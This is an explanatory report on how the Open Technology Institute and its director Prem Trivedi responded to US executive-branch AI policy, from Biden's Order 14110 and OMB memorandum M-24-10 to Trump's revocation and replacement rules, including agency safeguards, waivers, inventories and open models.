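# Prem Trivedi on US Executive-Branch AI Policy, from Biden's Order to Trump

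## Trivedi's role and the policies he commented on

Prem Trivedi is a lawyer who served as policy director of the Open Technology Institute (OTI), the technology policy programme of the think tank New America, and became the institute's director in September 2025. Between 2023 and 2025, OTI commented, sometimes with other New America programmes, on how the White House directs the federal government's dealings with artificial intelligence. President Biden set his AI policy mainly through an executive order and a memorandum from his budget office. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, and his budget office replaced the memorandum in April 2025.

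### Trivedi and the institute

In its fifteenth-anniversary report, the Open Technology Institute (OTI, 2025) dates its founding to 2009, when the public interest advocate Sascha Meinrath led a team of mostly technologists who helped communities build their own wireless networks. After 2014, OTI moved from writing software to policy and advocacy, working mainly on subjects such as surveillance, net neutrality and broadband prices. By 2025 it counted AI among its three objectives because it believed that technologies with a large effect on society should serve democratic values and the public interest. The report's list of supporters over the years includes Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft, as well as the Ford and MacArthur foundations and the US State Department. The list has no amounts or dates, so it doesn't show who paid for the AI work, but the names are relevant when OTI comments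 on rules that affect AI companies.

Trivedi has worked in government and industry. According to American University, where he is a senior fellow in the law school's Tech, Law, & Security Program, he was a counselor and attorney-adviser at the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency that deals with the overlap of counterterrorism, technology and civil liberties. From December 2018 to February 2022 he was a public policy adviser at Meta, where he helped set the company's privacy priorities and advised teams on building products that protect privacy. He has a law degree from Harvard and has also worked on governance and foreign policy in India. He is an adjunct professor at Georgetown University, where, according to Tech Policy Press, he teaches a seminar on governance in the digital age.

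Trivedi was policy director by May 2024, when the trade publication Nextgov/FCW quoted him under that title in an article that New America's *Large-Language Models Demand Huge Amounts of Data* (2024) reproduces in part. New America's *Building a Better Big Tech Mouse Trap* (2025), a notice about a panel he joined, still gave him that title a year later. In a Bluesky post on 15 September 2025, he welcomed his appointment as director. The anniversary report of the same month still carries a letter from Lilian Coral as head of OTI, so the handover evidently happened around then. His Bluesky profile gave the new title in early December 2025, and biographies that call him policy director are out of date. Whether he still holds the post in late 2026 is unconfirmed.

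### Whom each kind of policy binds

A statute is the strongest of the four kinds of document relevant here. Congress passes it, and it can bind companies and private individuals as well as agencies. Only another act of Congress or a court ruling that it is unconstitutional can undo it.

An executive order comes from the president alone and tells executive-branch officials how to use powers that the Constitution or a statute already gives them. It can apply to a private company only where such a power exists. Order 14110, Biden's main order on AI, ended with the usual clause saying that it gave no one a right to sue the government. A person wrongly refused a benefit by an agency's software would have needed to sue under some other law. The next president can revoke an order with a signature.

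The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), a White House office, issues memoranda that set management rules for federal agencies, which must follow them. These rules affect companies mostly as suppliers, because they shape what an agency may buy and what it must ask of a vendor. OMB can rescind a memorandum by issuing another one, so a memorandum is about as easy to undo as an executive order. But it does not automatically lapse when the order behind it is revoked. Congress had directed OMB in the AI in Government Act of 2020 to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI, so M-24-10, the memorandum OMB issued under Biden, had some legal basis apart from Order 14110. It remained in effect for about ten weeks after the order was revoked.

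The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president, published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights with a notice that it was non-binding and did not constitute government policy. The Blueprint mattered because later documents took up its ideas, and it contained nothing for a new president to revoke.

About two weeks after Biden signed the order, Friedler, Haven and Chen (2023), in *How the AI Executive Order and OMB memo introduce accountability*, called it and the draft memorandum important steps, but added that Congress would still have to act to write the protections into law. OTI noticed the same gap. Its analysis of the order, New America's *Unpacking the White House’s Executive Order on AI* (2023), described Biden's approach as "a rough template that Congress could adapt", but Congress did not adapt it before Trump took office.

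Revoking an order ends its instructions to agencies, but it does not by itself withdraw what they have already produced under it. A technical guide stays published until the agency takes it down, and a formal regulation usually stays in force until the agency completes a new round of notice and public comment. Trump's team therefore needed a second order, three days after the revocation, to have officials review the work done under Order 14110 and decide what to suspend, revise or rescind.

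### What the Blueprint and Order 14110 contained

The Blueprint set out five principles for automated systems that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to essential services:

- **Safe and effective systems.** Developers should test a system before they deploy it, monitor it afterwards, and be ready to withdraw it.
- **Algorithmic discrimination protections.** A system should not treat people worse because of race, sex, disability or another characteristic that the law protects.
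- **Data privacy.** People should have a say over how others use data about them, and a system should collect only what it needs.
- **Notice and explanation.** People should know that an automated system is in use and understand how it contributed to a decision about them.
- **Human alternatives, consideration and fallback.** Where appropriate, people should be able to opt out and reach a human being who can put an error right.

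These principles concern people subject to a decision, such as tenants, patients or benefits applicants. Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, took up these principles and also addressed the dangers of the most powerful models. It ran to more than a hundred pages. Brookings' *Will the White House AI Executive Order deliver on its promises* counts eight guiding principles in the order, ranging from safety standards and workers' interests to American leadership abroad and the government's own use of AI.

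The order's best-known provision, as Lawfare summarises it, required large AI developers and cloud providers to share their safety tests and other critical information with the government. The duty fell on companies developing what the order called dual-use foundation models, meaning large general-purpose models that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as helping someone design a biological weapon. A company had to tell the Department of Commerce about its training plans, how it guarded against theft of the model's weights (the numbers produced by training that make the model work), and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously. Until Commerce settled on a definition, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. This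 provision intervened more in private business than any other part of the order, and Biden could include it only because the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the government demand information from industry.

According to New America, the same part of the order required the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal body that develops technical standards, to write guidelines and best practices for trustworthy AI that industry could adopt by consensus. These included a companion on generative AI to NIST's existing AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to finding and managing the risks of an AI system. NIST does not police companies, so they would follow the guidelines only by choice or where another authority required it. Commerce also had to assess the risks of synthetic content and write guidance on watermarking and on authenticating the government's own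 digital material.

The order's civil rights provisions built directly on the Blueprint. They directed the Attorney General to address AI-related discrimination and civil rights violations, particularly in criminal justice, and directed agencies to prevent and remedy discrimination when they used AI to run federal programmes and administer benefits. They also covered housing, financial services and federal hiring. Other sections dealt with workers, consumers, patients, passengers and students.

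The privacy section was more limited because Biden could not create a general privacy law for companies by executive order. The White House asked Congress to pass one in the fact sheet accompanying the order. Biden did direct agencies to invest in privacy-enhancing technologies, such as differential privacy, which adds carefully measured random noise to statistics so that a reader can learn about a population without learning much about any one person in it.

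Finally, the order told OMB to write rules for the government's own use of AI. OMB had a draft within days. It would require each agency to appoint a Chief AI Officer, publish an inventory of its uses of AI, and apply minimum safeguards wherever AI affected people's rights or safety. It did not cover national security systems. The draft was OTI's main chance to influence the policy, because OMB asked the public to comment on it.

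### The sequence of events

| Date | Document or decision | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights | The White House published five non-binding principles |
| 30 October 2023 | Executive Order 14110 | Biden gave instructions on AI to agencies across the government |
| November 2023 | Draft OMB memorandum | OMB invited comments on rules for agencies' use of AI |
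| 28 March 2024 | M-24-10 | OMB issued the final rules |
| 20 January 2025 | Revocation of Order 14110 | Trump withdrew the order; M-24-10 stayed in force |
| 23 January 2025 | Executive Order 14179 | Trump ordered a review of work done under Order 14110, a revision of M-24-10 and a new AI Action Plan |
| April 2025 | M-25-21 | OMB rescinded M-24-10 and replaced it |

The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *Office of Management and Budget Memorandum on Use of AI in Government* dates the draft memorandum to 1 November 2023. The Office of Management and Budget (2023) gave the public until 5 December to respond, and OTI filed its comments on the last day, according to New America's *OTI Welcomes OMB Guidance on AI, Suggests Improvements* (2023).

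On 6 February 2025, the White House science office asked for ideas for the AI Action Plan that Trump had ordered, according to *Request for Information*, a page by the Center for AI and Digital Policy. The next filing was New America's reply on 15 March, which urged the administration to build on existing foundations. Order 14110 had already been revoked, but M-24-10, one of the most important of those foundations, remained in force for a few more weeks, although OMB was already under instructions to revise it.

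### Who wrote what

Trivedi was the institute's policy director for much of the period, but the documents do not support reading all of this as his personal opinion. The November 2023 analysis uses "we", refers to its writer as OTI and names no individual. The notice of the December 2023 comments credits them to OTI and also names nobody. Both date from some months before May 2024, so even his title at the time needs separate evidence.

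New America (2025) submitted the March 2025 filing in the name of its Technology & Democracy Programs, a group that includes OTI, according to New America's *OTI Joins Organizations in Signing onto the People's AI Action Plan* (2025). Trivedi was policy director at the time and may well have worked on the filing, but his post does not establish that he wrote it. The People's AI Action Plan, which OTI signed in July 2025 shortly before the administration released its own plan, is even less directly tied to him, because it came from a coalition of organisations and a signatory may accept wording it would not have chosen.

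Most of what Trivedi has written or said under his own name concerns subjects other than executive-branch AI policy. On 15 January 2025, five days before the revocation, Project Syndicate published an article by him and Coral about a Texas law that makes websites check their users' ages. In the Nextgov/FCW article of May 2024, he spoke about AI directly, but he was discussing legislation before Congress, not the president's orders. He said that any privacy framework should include data minimisation (collecting no more personal data than a purpose requires) and data security, and that the race to gather training data made both more pressing. In November 2025, he and Matt Steinberg, a former OTI policy fellow, published a brief on the privacy and security problems of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf.

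Trivedi's Bluesky account is more relevant to the subject, but it is weak evidence of his views. In July 2025 he reposted another user's objection to a reported White House plan. The user argued that the plan would violate the First Amendment by making federal contracts depend on unrelated speech. Trivedi had earlier reposted criticism of a proposal in Congress to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. People often repost things they agree with, and these reposts are consistent with OTI's positions, but he added no comment of his own.

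## What OTI praised and criticised in Biden's order and agency rules

OTI welcomed Biden's order. Its analysis of 10 November 2023, eleven days after the signing, treated the order and OMB's draft rules for agencies as a single policy. OTI concluded that the administration had made democratic values an explicit part of policy, given the prevention of harm the same weight as innovation, combined two approaches to regulation that people often treat as rivals, and made room for public participation. OTI made most of its criticisms a month later, when it advised OMB on how to make agencies more accountable.

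### Rights and risks

Regulators who take a rights-based approach start with people's rights, such as equal treatment or a chance to contest a decision, and make whoever runs a system honour them in every case. In a risk-based approach, they estimate how likely a product is to cause harm and how bad the harm would be, then require its maker or user to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The two approaches can lead to different conclusions. If software wrongly turned away two in every hundred eligible applicants for a benefit, a risk manager might accept it because clerks had made more mistakes. A rights-based regulator would still insist that the agency tell those applicants, hear their side and correct the error.

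OTI classified the Blueprint as rights-based and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework as risk-based. In its analysis published by New America, OTI credited the administration with rejecting "a false choice" between the two approaches and showing Congress that one policy could include both.

The final memorandum, M-24-10, combined the two kinds of duty. In *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, OMB's director, Shalanda Young (2024), required agencies to test and monitor their systems, as a product regulator would, and to notify people and hear their appeals. But an official could waive the duty to notify someone if it would get in the way of critical agency operations. A strict believer in rights would not accept the agency's convenience as a reason. Agencies still owed people any notice that the Constitution or a statute required,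 as OMB's reply to public comments, *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), makes clear. Above that legal minimum, M-24-10 let officials weigh rights against other things.

OTI thought Biden had put preventing harm on an equal footing with innovation, breaking with a long US tradition of leaving new technologies mostly alone and dealing with their risks at the margins. OMB's later decisions fit that description. Some commenters wanted OMB to ban particular uses of AI, such as predictive policing and emotion recognition, and others wanted agencies to hold off on adopting AI until they had finished the preliminary work in Biden's order. OMB refused both requests and prohibited no category of use outright. It said that promoting innovation was a core objective of the memorandum and that agencies would have to drop any use whose benefits did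 not meaningfully outweigh its risks.

OTI praised the order for naming safety, equity, civil rights and civil liberties as values and for directing agencies to act on them. It thought this would show American companies and foreign governments that the US approach would focus on the relationship between AI and democratic health.

OTI praised public participation but regretted that the voluntary commitments AI companies had announced at the White House, parts of which the order took up, "did not reflect meaningful civil society input". Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a nonprofit that studies the social effects of AI, had a related worry. In the institute's *Biden Signs Executive Order to Oversee and Invest in AI*, she commended the order's attention to labour, civil rights and privacy, but warned that companies were trying to "set a self-regulatory tone". When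 companies settle the first version of a policy with the White House, everyone else has to start from the companies' text when arguing for changes. OMB consulted more openly on its draft and received 208 written submissions in just over a month, though it turned down requests for more time.

### The order as a template for Congress

One objection to OTI's claim that the order gave Congress "a rough template" is that no order can replace a privacy statute. Jon Keegan, introducing a guide to the order by journalists at The Markup, wrote that the lack of a comprehensive federal law on AI limited what Biden could do. On privacy, Biden could order agencies to examine the personal data they bought from brokers, but only Congress could pass a general law. M-24-10 did not fill the gap even for the government's own systems, because Young defined the risks it covered to exclude the privacy, security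 and confidentiality of the data that developers use to train a model or that agencies feed into it. Other federal privacy policies continued to apply to that data.

Trivedi's own remarks support this objection. According to New America, he said in the Nextgov/FCW article of May 2024, about six weeks after OMB issued the final rules, that "a baseline federal standard" on privacy and data security was essential to regulating AI development. Evidently he thought a privacy law was still needed after the executive action. Data minimisation, which he wanted in any such law, would take effect much earlier than OMB's safeguards in M-24-10, which applied only once an agency was using, building or buying a system. For example, a shop that may keep a customer's address only until it has delivered a parcel has less data to hand over to an AI developer later.

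Data minimisation can conflict with another of OTI's aims, preventing discrimination. To find out whether a system works worse for one ethnic group, an agency needs to know who belongs to that group. Some commenters told OMB that agencies would struggle to get such data, while others cited minimisation as a reason not to collect more. OMB decided that agencies should work with the data they already had. That avoids new collection, but an agency with no demographic records may not notice that its system works worse for some groups. The same conflict would arise under a privacy statute built on Trivedi's principle.

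The order also lasted less than fifteen months. That is a strong reason not to rely on an order for lasting protection, but a weaker objection to OTI's modest claim, because Congress can copy a revoked document as easily as one in force. A bigger problem is that most of the order instructed agencies. To regulate private lenders or employers, Congress would have to add a regulator, penalties and perhaps a right to sue. The rules for agencies were easier to adapt because OMB had already worked out which systems to cover and what their users must do. When a commenter doubted that OMB could make agencies stop using non-compliant AI, OMB cited the Advancing American AI Act in addition to the AI in Government Act.

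### How M-24-10 worked

In M-24-10, OMB declined to cover automated decision systems in general, because some of them involve no AI. A federal agency that lends directly to home buyers, for example, would first have had to work out whether its software for scoring applications counted as AI. A model that had learned from past loans counted, however simple it was, but a program that only applied fixed rules, such as a limit on debt relative to income, did not.

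Agencies then had to classify their AI. It was rights-impacting if its output served as a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or similarly significant effect on a particular person's or organisation's rights, opportunities or access to critical government services. The test for safety-impacting AI was similar, but concerned human life and well-being, the environment, critical infrastructure and strategic assets. Young also listed uses that agencies had to presume fell into one of these categories. The rights-impacting list included mortgage underwriting and tenant screening, so the lending software would need safeguards unless the agency's Chief AI Officer decided, based on a documented risk assessment, that it did not meet the definition. The officer might argue, for example, that the software only put files in order and that a loan officer judged each one afresh.

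Before using the software, the agency had to complete an impact assessment that covered the expected benefit, with a measure such as shorter waits for a decision, the risks, and whether the data suited the task. The agency then had to test the software in conditions as close as possible to real lending. Someone not directly involved in developing the software had to review the results, but that reviewer could be the agency's own Chief AI Officer.

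Because the software was rights-impacting, the agency also had to look for discrimination. It would check whether the model used protected characteristics such as race or age, or could use a stand-in for them, such as a postcode, and would compare the model's accuracy across demographic groups. If the agency could not adequately reduce a risk of unlawful discrimination, it had to stop using the software for decisions. It also had to consult the communities that the software would affect.

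Once the software was in use, the agency had to monitor it, retest it at least once a year, and train staff to avoid automation bias, the tendency to defer too readily to a computer's suggestions. It also had to tell applicants about the software.

The safeguards for individuals would matter most when the software made a mistake. In Keegan and his colleagues' guide, Malena Carollo wrote that tenant-screening algorithms are often inaccurate, and that Latinos face a particular risk of false matches because they tend to have fewer unique last names. If the lending software attached a stranger's debts to an applicant in the same way, the agency would have to notify her of the refusal, give her a way to contact it and tell her about any right of appeal. Where practicable, it would also need to have a person reconsider her case and let applicants choose a human decision over the software's. It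 would not have to explain the software's result unless another rule required it.

The agency would list the software in its public yearly AI use case inventory, mark it as rights-impacting and report how it was managing the risks. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies did not have to publish such inventories. Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to comply or stop using the AI, and could ask OMB for an extension of up to a year. A Chief AI Officer could also waive a requirement for a particular system if meeting it would increase the overall risk to people's safety or rights, or would be "an unacceptable impediment" to the agency's most important work.

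Private banks and landlords using the same software had no duties to their applicants under these rules, and neither did local housing authorities, even those that ran on federal money. *Priorities for Office of Management and Budget Memorandum on Agency Use* (2024), the Center for Democracy and Technology's digest of requests from civil society groups, included one to list AI uses by public housing authorities. But OMB would not extend its safeguards to state and local bodies that administer federally funded programmes.

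### OTI's comments and the final text

In its comments of 5 December 2023, OTI generally welcomed the substance of the draft, according to New America. It highlighted the draft's attempt to encourage innovation in government while protecting rights, its detail on how agencies should protect those rights, and its "helpful suggestion" that intelligence agencies also follow the guidance. OTI also made five recommendations for strengthening accountability, including on public transparency, the discretion of Chief AI Officers, the scope of exemptions, and remedies for people harmed by AI decisions.

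New America's notice gives the subjects of these recommendations but not their wording, and other groups asked for similar things. The Brennan Center's *Comments Submitted to the Office of Management and Budget on Draft Guidance*, for example, urged OMB to tighten the standards for waivers, oversee them and publish as much as possible about agencies' use of AI. It is therefore hard to credit OTI with any particular change, but comparing Young's November 2023 draft with the text she issued in March shows how far OMB moved on the subjects OTI raised.

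| Subject | Draft | Final memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Rights-impacting AI | Output is "a basis" for a decision that affects an individual or community | Output is "a principal basis" for a decision about a specific individual or entity |
| Waivers | Agency reports each one to OMB within 30 days | The same, plus yearly certification and a public summary with reasons |
| Notice to individuals | Where practicable, when AI meaningfully influences a decision about them | When the use of AI results in an adverse decision about them |
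| Explanations | Strongly encouraged | Only where existing rules require them |
| Human reconsideration | Required | Required where practicable |
| Opting out | Where practicable | Where practicable, with exceptions for investigating fraud, cyber incidents and crime, and a special waiver for undue hardship to the agency |
| Deadline for safeguards | 1 August 2024 | 1 December 2024 |

OMB moved furthest on transparency. Besides the public summaries of waivers, it told agencies to share their custom-made AI code and models, with some exceptions. It refused to make agencies publish source code and training data for all their systems, because existing laws and policies limited what they could release.

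The final text was weaker on remedies in several places. EPIC's *OMB Finalizes Long-Awaited Guidance on Federal AI Use* (2024) counts the prominent opt-out among OMB's improvements, but the draft already required one, and the final version added exceptions. OMB presented these as clarifications for limited circumstances. The exception for fraud investigations makes sense, since people committing fraud could otherwise opt out of detection. The exception for undue hardship is harder to defend, because an agency that had cut its staff after automating a service could cite the cost of providing a human alternative. OMB did strengthen the requirement to notify individuals by removing the words "where practicable" and requiring agencies to mention any right of appeal.

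OMB let Chief AI Officers keep their discretion over waivers. Commenters had proposed time limits, periodic reviews or no waivers at all, but OMB chose yearly certification and public disclosure. It also kept the exemption for national security systems, explaining that Biden's order had reserved them for a separate memorandum.

### Waivers, exemptions and the "principal basis" test

The Brennan Center (2024), a law and policy institute at New York University, responded to the final rules on the day OMB released them. Faiza Patel, who directs its national security programme, called the safeguards "much-needed checks" but thought agencies had too much leeway to avoid them. She wanted exemptions only in exceptional circumstances, with OMB reviewing and challenging them. The rules required agencies to report exemptions to OMB and generally disclose them, but did not require anyone outside the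 agency to approve them.

Two details of M-24-10 strengthen her case. An agency that needed a few more months to comply had to get OMB's permission, and OMB would not renew an extension after the first year. But a Chief AI Officer could waive a requirement indefinitely without OMB's approval, as long as the officer informed OMB afterwards and certified the waiver each year. The officer's duties also included promoting the benefits of AI inside the agency and to the public, which was a reason to see a slow safeguard as an unacceptable impediment.

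OMB argued that it had several ways to oversee agencies and did not need to commit in advance to particular penalties. Public summaries would also give journalists and groups like OTI something to challenge. The summaries are an improvement on the draft, but their value depends on agencies giving honest reasons and on someone with influence reading them. A rejected mortgage applicant would gain little from a summary published months later.

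EPIC objected to the phrase "principal basis". Amos Toh of the Brennan Center told the Federal News Network that there were two critical loopholes, waivers and Chief AI Officers' power to decide what met that test. In the lending example, a loan officer might see the software's score next to the applicant's file and agree with the score nearly every time. The agency could describe the score as one input among many, even though it settled the outcome in practice. Young's definition of AI risk covered systems that merely inform a decision, so OMB recognised the problem but applied the safeguards to fewer systems.

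The list of presumed uses reduced the problem EPIC raised. It covered AI that "significantly influence[s]" an outcome, which is an easier test to meet, and a Chief AI Officer had to document the reasons and report to OMB to exclude a listed system. EPIC's objection is therefore strongest for new uses of AI that OMB had not thought to list.

The ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, praised the breadth of that list but said that exceptions for national security and law enforcement significantly undercut it. The list included police uses such as facial recognition and crime forecasting, but agencies could withhold sensitive law enforcement information from their inventories, which would make it harder for outsiders to check whether they were applying the safeguards. Some commenters on the draft also feared that agencies would label an immigration or policing system as national security because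 it had a minor security function. OMB answered that federal law restricts that label and that agencies cannot apply it lightly. Even if agencies never misused the label, the exemption covered some of the government's most serious decisions about individuals, including, as the ACLU pointed out, whom to watch and whom to put on a watchlist. OTI had welcomed the suggestion that intelligence agencies follow the draft guidance anyway, though they were not required to do so.

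## The case for keeping the safeguards after the revocation

In 2023, OTI asked OMB to strengthen its draft rules for agencies. By March 2025, it was asking a new administration to keep OMB's final rules. OTI signed two joint letters on 6 March, and New America submitted its filing on the AI Action Plan on 15 March. Trivedi signed none of the three. The letters list only organisations, and he appears only in a footnote to the filing, as co-author of a report on open AI models.

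### What Order 14179 directed

Trump's Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), made it US policy to preserve and extend the country's dominance in AI, for the sake of national security, a competitive economy and human flourishing. He gave his advisers 180 days to write the Action Plan. They were also to review the work done under Order 14110 for rules that conflicted with the new policy. If agencies couldn't change those rules immediately, they were to grant every exemption the rules permitted until they could. For M-24-10, this could have meant waiving safeguards before OMB revised the memo.

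OMB had 60 days, until 24 March, to revise M-24-10 and its companion memo on buying AI, M-24-18, "as necessary" to fit the policy. That wording allowed OMB to keep much of the existing guidance.

Trump's stated reason for the revocation was that Biden had held American companies back. In the fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025), White House officials said that "unnecessarily burdensome requirements for companies developing and deploying AI" would stifle innovation, but they named no company or project that the requirements had stopped. They also credited the new order with revoking Biden's, though Trump had done that three days earlier in Order 14148, according to CounselStack. Trump went further that December in another order, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), accusing Biden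 of an attempt to "paralyze this industry". The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, backed the revocation in *Best practices for development of a federal artificial intelligence action plan*, its response to the same request that New America answered.

The complaint about companies fits the part of Order 14110 that made developers of the largest models report their training plans and safety tests. It fits M-24-10 poorly, because the memorandum affected companies mainly as suppliers, and Young recommended most of the contract terms without requiring them. A better argument against M-24-10, which the White House did not spell out, is that if safeguards slow agencies down, the public waits longer for whatever improvements AI can bring.

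### The argument from trust

New America (2025) based its case on Trump's own goal of human flourishing. It argued that AI can't help people flourish unless they trust it enough to adopt it, and that this trust depends on AI being safe, effective and fair. The government should therefore keep testing its systems, disclose where it uses them and protect people from harm. New America added that Trump had endorsed much of this in his first term, so his Action Plan should build on it.

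New America relied on official statements to connect trust with adoption, quoting Trump's Order 13960 of December 2020 and a bipartisan House task force that had called trust "a necessary component for the widespread adoption of AI". These sources suited the audience, and the administration hardly disputed the point. In its January fact sheet, it took credit for fostering public trust through the 2020 order, and OMB replaced M-24-10 with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. But politicians' statements are not evidence of how much trust affects adoption.

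The connection is plausible for a consumer choosing a chatbot but weaker for government, because someone claiming a disability benefit can't take her claim elsewhere if she distrusts the agency's software. In one of the 6 March letters, the Federation of American Scientists (2025) and its co-signatories, including OTI, cited surveys by the communications firm Edelman as evidence that people had little trust in companies or agencies to use AI safely. They also noted that agencies had reported more than 1,700 uses of AI in 2024, three times as many as the year before. Better reporting probably explains some of that increase, but agencies evidently did not wait for the public's trust before adopting AI. The figures also can't show whether the minimum practices help or hinder adoption, because the deadline for following them was not until December 2024.

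New America's evidence that testing leads to trust was an analogy. It quoted a 2025 paper in which Laura Weidinger, Hanna Wallach and colleagues argued that people can trust bridges, medicines and food because of rigorous assessment. But a drug company has to satisfy an outside regulator, while an agency could review its own AI under M-24-10. Testing also can't reassure people who never hear of it, and few benefit claimants will read an inventory. Some disclosures may even reduce trust, such as a letter telling a man that software contributed to the refusal of his claim.

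A stronger argument for New America would have been that safeguards make AI trustworthy, whether or not people then trust it. If testing exposes a faulty fraud detector before it leads to false accusations, the agency benefits even if public opinion doesn't change.

New America also argued that American AI needed rigorous evaluation to outperform its competitors. Its own example of competition doesn't fit this argument well. It worried that capable Chinese models such as DeepSeek's could underpin AI infrastructure around the world, but it attributed this to their quality and China's willingness to share them, not to a reputation for safety. Trust may still play some part, since outsiders can inspect an open model.

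### What M-24-10 inherited from Trump

Trump signed Order 13960, the White House's *Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Government* (2020), seven weeks before he left office. The order set nine principles for agencies, including that their AI be lawful, reliable, understandable and regularly monitored, and required agencies to publish yearly inventories of their AI. Biden's OMB openly built on the order, and Young gave Chief AI Officers the duties that Trump had assigned to a responsible official in each agency.

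| Subject | Order 13960 | M-24-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Inventories | Yearly and public, except for classified or sensitive uses | Also identify rights- and safety-impacting uses and describe their risks |
| Benefits and risks | Agencies seek uses whose benefits "significantly outweigh" the risks | Agencies should not use covered AI unless its benefits "meaningfully outweigh" the risks |
| Testing | Regular testing against the principles | Realistic testing before use, a separate review and yearly retesting |
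| AI that falls short | Agencies plan to fix or retire it, as resources allow | Agencies stop using it by a fixed date, unless they have an extension or waiver |
| Discrimination | Compliance with civil rights law | Also a comparison of the AI's performance across demographic groups |
| People affected by a decision | No individual notice, appeal or opt-out | Notice, human reconsideration and opt-out, with exceptions |
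| Independent regulatory agencies | Not covered | Covered |

The claim of continuity is strong for the inventories and moderately strong for testing. On benefits and risks, Trump's wording was arguably stricter than Biden's, though he attached no procedure to it. The protections for individuals, however, came from elsewhere. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst 2026) traces OMB's rules to a decade of advocacy in civil society, industry and academia, which led to the Blueprint and, directly from there, to Biden's memorandum. A Trump official who compared the two texts could fairly have objected that New America wanted him to keep Biden's additions as well as the parts that began with Trump.

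New America could have made more of what Congress did between Trump's two terms. In a passage of the Advancing American AI Act reproduced by CustomsMobile, Congress told OMB to consider Order 13960's principles when writing its guidance on agencies' AI. That gave the principles some standing in law, whoever was president. Still, a policy isn't good just because Trump once had a similar one, and he was free to change his mind. The continuity argument mainly made it harder for the White House to dismiss the inventories as a burden Biden had invented.

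### The request to keep inventories and minimum practices

New America asked OMB to keep M-24-10's minimum practices, its inventories and the related transparency rules. It argued that the minimum practices would save taxpayers money because agencies would waste less on harmful AI and face fewer avoidable lawsuits. It didn't estimate the savings or the cost of the testing and paperwork. The argument is plausible for a single bad system, since testing a fraud detector on old cases costs less than sending false accusations and withdrawing them. But many of the systems M-24-10 covered would have worked well without the practices, so the net effect on spending is uncertain.

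Lawsuits are harder to predict. Better testing should prevent some, but a person who learns that software led to her being refused has more reason to challenge the decision. In the other letter of 6 March, the ACLU (2025) and its allies gave a better reason for telling her, which holds even if notice costs money. They argued from due process that the government should not deprive people of life, liberty or property without notice and a chance to contest the decision.

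New America's most topical argument concerned the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team Trump had set up in January. Citing press reports that DOGE was applying AI to Americans' sensitive data, New America said that the Action Plan should set clear standards for agencies' use of AI and require them to disclose it. But M-24-10 was in force at the time, and keeping it would not have been enough to deal with DOGE, because it left the privacy of data fed into AI to other policies and a yearly inventory might reveal such a use only months later.

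### The coalition's legal claim

In the filing, New America cited the ACLU's letter to Russell Vought, the new director of OMB, writing that thirteen organisations had emphasised that the repeal of Order 14110 "does not require agencies to stop publishing use case inventories". New America didn't mention that OTI was one of the thirteen, so a reader might have taken the letter for independent support.

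New America also chose its own wording about the repeal. The coalition had written that the inventories and minimum practices "are mandated by federal law". New America's conclusion follows from that for the inventories, because the Advancing American AI Act requires each agency to "prepare and maintain" one, whatever happens to the order. The amount of detail was more open to change, so the Federation of American Scientists' letter urged OMB to keep the inventories as detailed as they were. Its signatories added that companies can use the inventories to see what agencies need and tailor their products to those needs, a commercial reason that suited the new administration.

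The coalition's claim was too strong when applied to the minimum practices. The coalition relied on the AI in Government Act, in which Congress told OMB to issue guidance on best practices for finding and reducing discrimination and unintended consequences. OMB could issue such guidance without requiring agencies to offer an opt-out or have a person reconsider a decision. EPIC (2025), another signatory, was more careful in its own summary, which described the provisions as "undergirded by existing federal law".

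FedScoop pointed out that Vought had signed the first-term OMB guidance cited in the Federation's letter. The ACLU's coalition quoted the same guidance at length on transparency and discrimination. But the guidance was a looser precedent than Order 13960, because it dealt with how agencies should regulate AI in the private sector, while M-24-10 dealt with agencies' own use of AI.

### NIST, shared computing and open models

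Several of New America's eight recommendations called for public investment, which was easier to reconcile with Trump's aims. It wanted adequate funding for NIST and for the US AI Safety Institute, a body NIST had set up that worked on evaluating AI. It warned that job cuts at NIST threatened this work. It also objected when *Wired* reported that NIST no longer wanted scientific partners with expertise in AI fairness or safety and was instead looking for people committed to "removing ideological bias".

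New America was only partly right to insist that fairness and safety were not a political agenda. Measuring whether a system makes more mistakes about one group than another is a technical job, but deciding how large a gap to accept involves a value judgement. NIST can do the measuring and leave that judgement to others. New America was not alone in valuing the agency. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, found that NIST and its AI Risk Management Framework came up frequently in comments on the plan.

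New America also asked the administration to work with Congress to make the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) permanent. In this pilot programme, the government, large technology companies and scientific institutions gave others access to the infrastructure needed to study and build advanced models. New America thought it would help smaller players compete with the large companies.

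On open models, New America drew on work that Trivedi had co-written. Trivedi and Meysenburg (2024) wrote *Openness in Artificial Intelligence Models* as policy director and technologist at OTI, with a notice that the views were their own, not New America's. They treat openness as a matter of degree and look for five things: code that others can use and modify, licences that let them use the model, transparency about training data and weights, transparency about foreseeable threats and how to reduce them, and common standards that let people switch between models or connect them. A developer may offer only some of these, for example by releasing a model's weights but not its training data.

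Their case for openness rests largely on the history of software. When Linus Torvalds released the Linux kernel in 1991, he could not have known that it would run on billions of phones. Trivedi and Meysenburg expect open AI models to have similarly unforeseen uses. They also think openness can improve security, because researchers can run a model on their own machines and attack it in ways the owner of a closed model might forbid.

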